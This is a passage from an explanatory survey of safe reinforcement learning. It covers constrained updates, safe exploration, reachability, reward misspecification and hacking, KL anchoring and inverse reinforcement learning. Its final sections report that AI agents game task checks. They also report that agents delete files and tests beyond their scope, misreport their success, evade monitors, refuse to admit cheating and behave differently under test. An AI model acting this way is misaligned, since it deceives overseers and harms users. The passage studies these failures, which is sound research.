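Results from 2026 mainly reduce the computation or data needed, or weaken the assumptions. The method in the augmented Lagrangian paper adds a quadratic penalty for violations. To come within ε of the best return and of the limits, it needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as much work. Combined with neural networks, it performed about as well as heavily engineered alternatives on simulated robots. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, lowers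 the exponent to 3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much work. It also drops the common assumption that the program may start in any state, but its proof covers only the tabular case and a simple family of policies with hand-chosen features.

Those two papers don't address exploration of an unknown environment, but *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does. For problems small enough to represent in a table, it reduces the number of episodes needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many episodes under its analysis, rather than some 16,000 times as many under the earlier one.

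These theorems cover only the policy at the end of training, so the program may exceed its limits during training. A pump that learns on the real tank could make it overflow repeatedly, and the theorems would still hold. Papini and colleagues' guarantee applies to every update, but it concerns expected return and sets no separate limit on overflows.

### Staying out of dangerous states

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the program optimises and methods that change how it explores. The first group includes worst-case, risk-sensitive and constrained criteria, along with some measures from finance. TRVO came after their survey but belongs with the risk-sensitive methods. Monotonic improvement is closest to one of the survey's constrained criteria, which sets a minimum expected return. García and Fernández recommend this criterion when people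 already have a reasonably good policy and want to improve it.

A worst-case criterion would choose A over B, because A's worst outcome is 10 and B's is −100. It would make the same choice even if B caused an accident only once in a billion episodes, which is why García and Fernández consider it too restrictive. They criticise constrained criteria as too permissive. These criteria leave the designer to find a suitable threshold, and they don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

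Methods that change exploration are meant to keep the program out of dangerous states while it learns. García and Fernández argue that a program can't do this from its own experience alone, so someone has to supply outside knowledge. A program that explores at random has to enter a dangerous state before it can label the state as dangerous, and it may not be able to recover, as when a helicopter crashes.

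García and Fernández describe three ways to give a program outside knowledge. People can supply initial knowledge, let the program derive a policy from demonstrations, or provide a teacher that advises it during learning. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition used the first, starting its search with neural networks that copied error-free teachers. García and Fernández's algorithm, from *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012), starts from a robust but mediocre behaviour and improves it cautiously. They tested it on car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. A factory with a trusted pump controller would begin in the same way, but monotonic improvement measures safety by comparing average returns, while García and Fernández try to limit damage from the states the program enters.

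*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) observes that control engineers worked on safety long before reinforcement learning researchers did. One of their tools is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) survey in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. The engineer first defines a *failure set*, such as every state in which the tank is overflowing. The method then computes the states from which disturbances could force the system into that set whatever the controller does. If the pump takes a minute to stop, a nearly full tank may already be in such a state. A controller that keeps the system out of all these states never fails, provided the model and its limits on disturbances are correct.

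This protects every step, including those taken during learning, and good service can't compensate for an overflow. But it is hard to scale, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the standard grid-based version on systems with at most six. Newer methods learn an approximation from experience, with published results for up to 112 variables, but someone then has to check that the guarantee still holds.

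### The notions compared

| Notion | What it limits | When it applies | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Falls in expected return | At every update, with high probability | A reward that includes all damage | Rare accidents that other gains outweigh |
| Reward volatility (TRVO) | Variation in single-step rewards, in exchange for some return | At every update in theory, approximately in practice | The same reward and a choice of λ | Rare severe losses that add little variance |
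| Constrained decision process | Expected cost | On average over runs, usually for the final policy | A separate cost and a limit | Accidents during training, and bad runs offset by good ones |
| Learned harm cost (Safe RLHF) | Average predicted harm of replies | Once training has succeeded | Human judgements of harm | Mistakes of the cost model, and harmful replies offset by cautious ones |
| Avoidance of dangerous states | Entry into a failure set | At every step, including during learning | A model or other outside knowledge of the danger | Dangers outside the failure set, and errors in the model |

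## When the reward leaves out what matters

Suppose policy B still causes an accident in 1% of episodes, but the designer forgot to include accidents in the reward, so the program receives 12 every time. B's expected return is now 12 against A's 10, so monotonic improvement allows the switch from A to B. Risk aversion doesn't help, because B's recorded rewards never vary. Even a worst-case criterion ranks B higher, because B's lowest recorded reward is 12.

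A limit on accidents still rules B out if a separate cost records them, but a designer who left accidents out of the reward may leave them out of the cost too. A cost learned from human judgements likewise covers only the harms that the judges noticed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. That is a little too strong, since a constraint helps a designer who can name a harm but can't decide how to weigh it against the reward, though designers can't constrain a harm they haven't thought of.

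This mismatch between the reward a program is trained on and what its designers want is called *reward misspecification*. It contradicts the second premise of Papini and colleagues' inference, which is that the reward records every harm that matters.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the specified reward while doing badly by the intended one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $\tilde J$ for the expected return under the specified reward and J for the expected return under the intended one. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

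$$\tilde J(\pi)<\tilde J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)>J(\pi').$$

If the designer's intended reward for an accident is −388, B's intended return is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 388 = 8. Switching from A to B then raises the specified return from 10 to 12 and lowers the intended return from 10 to 8. (With the original −100, B's intended return would be 10.88. Forgetting the accidents would hide a harm without changing which policy ranks higher.)

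Skalse and colleagues considered restricting the definition of hacking to sequences of policies along which the specified return keeps rising. This makes no difference, because π followed by π′ is already such a sequence. Monotonic improvement therefore does not protect against a hackable reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the specified reward leaves out the kitchen, it and the owner's true reward are still unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. If it leaves out the bedroom as well, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

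Even in the first case, the two rewards can rank robots in opposite orders if a robot's behavior can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. One that cleans only the kitchen has a specified return of 0 and an intended return of 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If a program may use any randomised policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions rise in the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other, and a program that can adjust its probabilities freely can move in that direction. Restricting the program to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't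 remove the problem. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable rewards always exist, but Restelli's safe-update algorithms depend on small changes to randomised policies.

The theorem proves that a harmful direction exists, but not that a learning program will follow it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies that score badly on the specified reward and well on the intended one. They say that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

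### How often AI agents cheat

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking by language-model agents as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

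*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

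Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set.

These rates show that current agents sometimes satisfy a task's stated criteria without achieving its purpose, and the differences between models suggest that training has a large effect on how often this happens. The rates come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't show a trend, and they don't measure how often developers' training rewards are wrong. If a developer used a flawed check as the reward, a policy that learned to cheat it would count as an improvement, and a safe-update algorithm would keep that policy.

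### Small errors in the reward

Cautious updates protect against small errors in the reward. Suppose the specified and intended rewards differ by at most ε for every state and action. An update can change the gap between the two returns only by changing which states the program visits and what it does there.

A lemma in the 2021 article by Metelli and colleagues limits this change. Let D′ be the distance between the old and new policies, calculated like the distance D in the step-size formula. The lemma shows that the distribution of visited states shifts by at most γD′/(1 − γ). The new action probabilities add at most D′, so the distribution of states and actions together shifts by at most

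$$\frac{\gamma D'}{1-\gamma}+D'=\frac{D'}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each unit of shift changes the average error per step by at most ε, and a return is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. It follows that

$$\Big|\big[J(\pi')-J(\pi)\big]-\big[\tilde J(\pi')-\tilde J(\pi)\big]\Big|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\,D'}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the earlier step-size example, γ was 0.9 and the program followed its target policy in one decision out of 45, which makes D′ about 0.011. One update can then widen the gap between the two returns by at most 1.1ε. The guaranteed gain in specified return was about 0.011, so the intended return can't fall if ε is below about 0.01, or 1% of the reward's range.

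Smaller steps barely raise this tolerance, because the guaranteed gain shrinks along with the possible error. In the example, even with a tiny step, the tolerance is at most 0.02. The tolerance also falls as the policy improves and the target's advantage over it shrinks. If the advantage drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the program's tolerance falls to 0.001. With an ε of 0.005, the early updates would be safe, but later ones could each lower the intended return while the specified return kept rising.

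These losses can add up over many updates, but their total is bounded. Any policy's specified and intended returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), so if the specified return never falls, the intended return can't end up more than 2ε/(1 − γ) below where it started. When ε is 0.005, this limit is 0.1, on a scale where the best possible return is 10.

But leaving out an accident is a large error. In the example with A and B, the specified reward is wrong by 400 whenever an accident happens. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the specified and true rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

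### Staying near a trusted policy

Algorithms such as PPO keep each policy close only to the previous one, so many small updates can still lead far from the starting policy. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' probability distributions over possible replies.

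Laidlaw and colleagues explain why a fixed anchor can help when the reward is wrong. Designers choose a reward that suits the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A program that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the designers had not needed to account for it when they chose the reward.

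To make this precise, Laidlaw and colleagues take a trusted *base policy* and measure the correlation r between the specified and intended rewards over the states and actions that it visits. They require r to be positive. Reward hacking, in their definition, happens when optimising the specified reward produces a policy whose intended return is lower than the base policy's. Let $\tilde G$ and G be a new policy's gains over the base policy in specified and intended reward per step, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

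$$G\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.3. A gain of 0.4 in the specified reward then guarantees a gain of at least 0.125 in the intended reward, but a gain of 0.2 does not guarantee any improvement.

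Unlike the bound with ε, this one allows very large errors in situations that rarely arise under the base policy. It also doesn't cover actions that the base policy never takes, so if the base policy always chooses A, the bound guarantees nothing about B.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings, including a simulation of insulin dosing in which the specified reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives the median intended return from five training runs.

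| Training method | Intended return (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Specified reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −47.6 |
| Intended reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on action probabilities prevented a disaster but produced no improvement. A small change in policy, such as giving slightly smaller doses, can over time push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the lemma describes how such effects build up. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that act over many turns.

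The penalised results probably overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because each uses the penalty strength that gave the best intended return. A designer who doesn't know the intended reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

Both the theorem and the usual penalty for language models compare the new policy with the starting policy. If the starting policy already does harm that nobody has noticed, staying close to it can preserve that harm. The first premise of the safety inference, that the initial policy is safe, therefore needs separate evidence, which takes a lot of testing when harms are rare. A policy with B's accident rate of 1% would complete 100 trial episodes without an accident 37% of the time. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 accident-free episodes, and somebody has to be able to recognise an accident when it happens.

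Such tests are also a poor guide to behavior under conditions they don't include. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Someone who had tested those agents only individually could easily have mistaken them for a safe starting point.

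### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Designers can also avoid writing the reward themselves. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes an expert and infers what reward would explain the expert's behaviour. Restelli has co-written several papers on this. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli note in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that people dislike having to describe their intentions but are much more comfortable showing what they think is right. This work therefore addresses the safe-update papers' assumption that the reward records what matters.

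Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. An expert who always chooses A might value A at 10 and B at either 8 or −1,000. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Earlier algorithms used some rule to select one reward. In 2021, Metelli, Restelli and two co-authors instead studied how to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits them with the first analysis of how much data a program needs to do this while interacting with its environment.

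This *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which no action has a positive advantage over the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$A^{\pi_E}(s,a;r)\le 0\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

The 2023 paper assumes that the program can query both the environment and the expert in any state. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps, an error of η and a failure probability of δ, the authors prove that any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to at least

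$$\frac{H^3SA}{\eta^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as many queries, and doubling the length of an episode takes eight times as many. Simply sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of this limit.

This approach is useful for alignment because it makes explicit what the demonstrations leave open. The expert's policy is optimal under every reward in the set, so a program can't use the set to learn how to outperform the expert in the same environment. An inferred reward is more useful when circumstances change, but then the choice of reward matters. Suppose the two valuations of B reflect different penalties for an accident, and a safer version of B has an accident in only 0.1% of episodes. The new policy scores higher than A under the reward that values B at 8, but far lower than A under the one that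 values B at −1,000.

The theory also assumes that the expert behaves optimally. In the 2023 analysis, it matters only whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. If a pump operator once pressed the wrong button, the program would treat pressing it as optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the features a program uses leave out things the expert cared about.

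Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Restelli co-wrote *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), which shows that observing less skilled agents alongside an optimal expert can greatly narrow the set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) covers learning from a fixed dataset, where a program can learn only an inner and an outer approximation of the set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli return to choosing a single reward and pick one from the centre of the set.

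In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards without needing an optimal expert. They state in advance how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best policy, and keep only the rewards consistent with all these limits. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards. But the method requires knowing the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. A constant reward always remains in the set, so they need a further rule to choose a useful reward. They tested the method on small grid worlds and on language-model fine-tuning.

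Skalse and colleagues regard learned rewards as "almost certainly hackable". They recommend training a policy on these rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. This seems sensible for inverse reinforcement learning too, where even perfect data is usually consistent with more than one reward.

### Problems that a correct reward leaves open

A program can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the pump program sees the tank through a camera, and a green strip marks the target band. In every training run the strip is halfway up the tank. "Keep the water at the strip" and "keep the water halfway up" then earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. If the factory later moves the strip, the program may competently keep the water at the old level. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Every update may have improved the return,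 and the reward would have penalised the mistake if it had come up in training.

Related evidence from language models involves flawed checks rather than a correct reward. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Anthropic also reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

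A program may also behave differently when tested. If anything in its input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, its policy can choose A in tests and B everywhere else. Engineers would then measure A's return, and any guarantee they calculated from it would hold only for the tests. Asking the program may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models in AISI's tests would not admit to cheating when asked. Zhang also found serious attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of coding sessions, including false claims that a reviewing agent had approved the work.

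The safe-update algorithms of Papini and colleagues partly avoid this problem when a program learns on the real machine, because its trial runs are then also ordinary operation, though any accident during them is also real.
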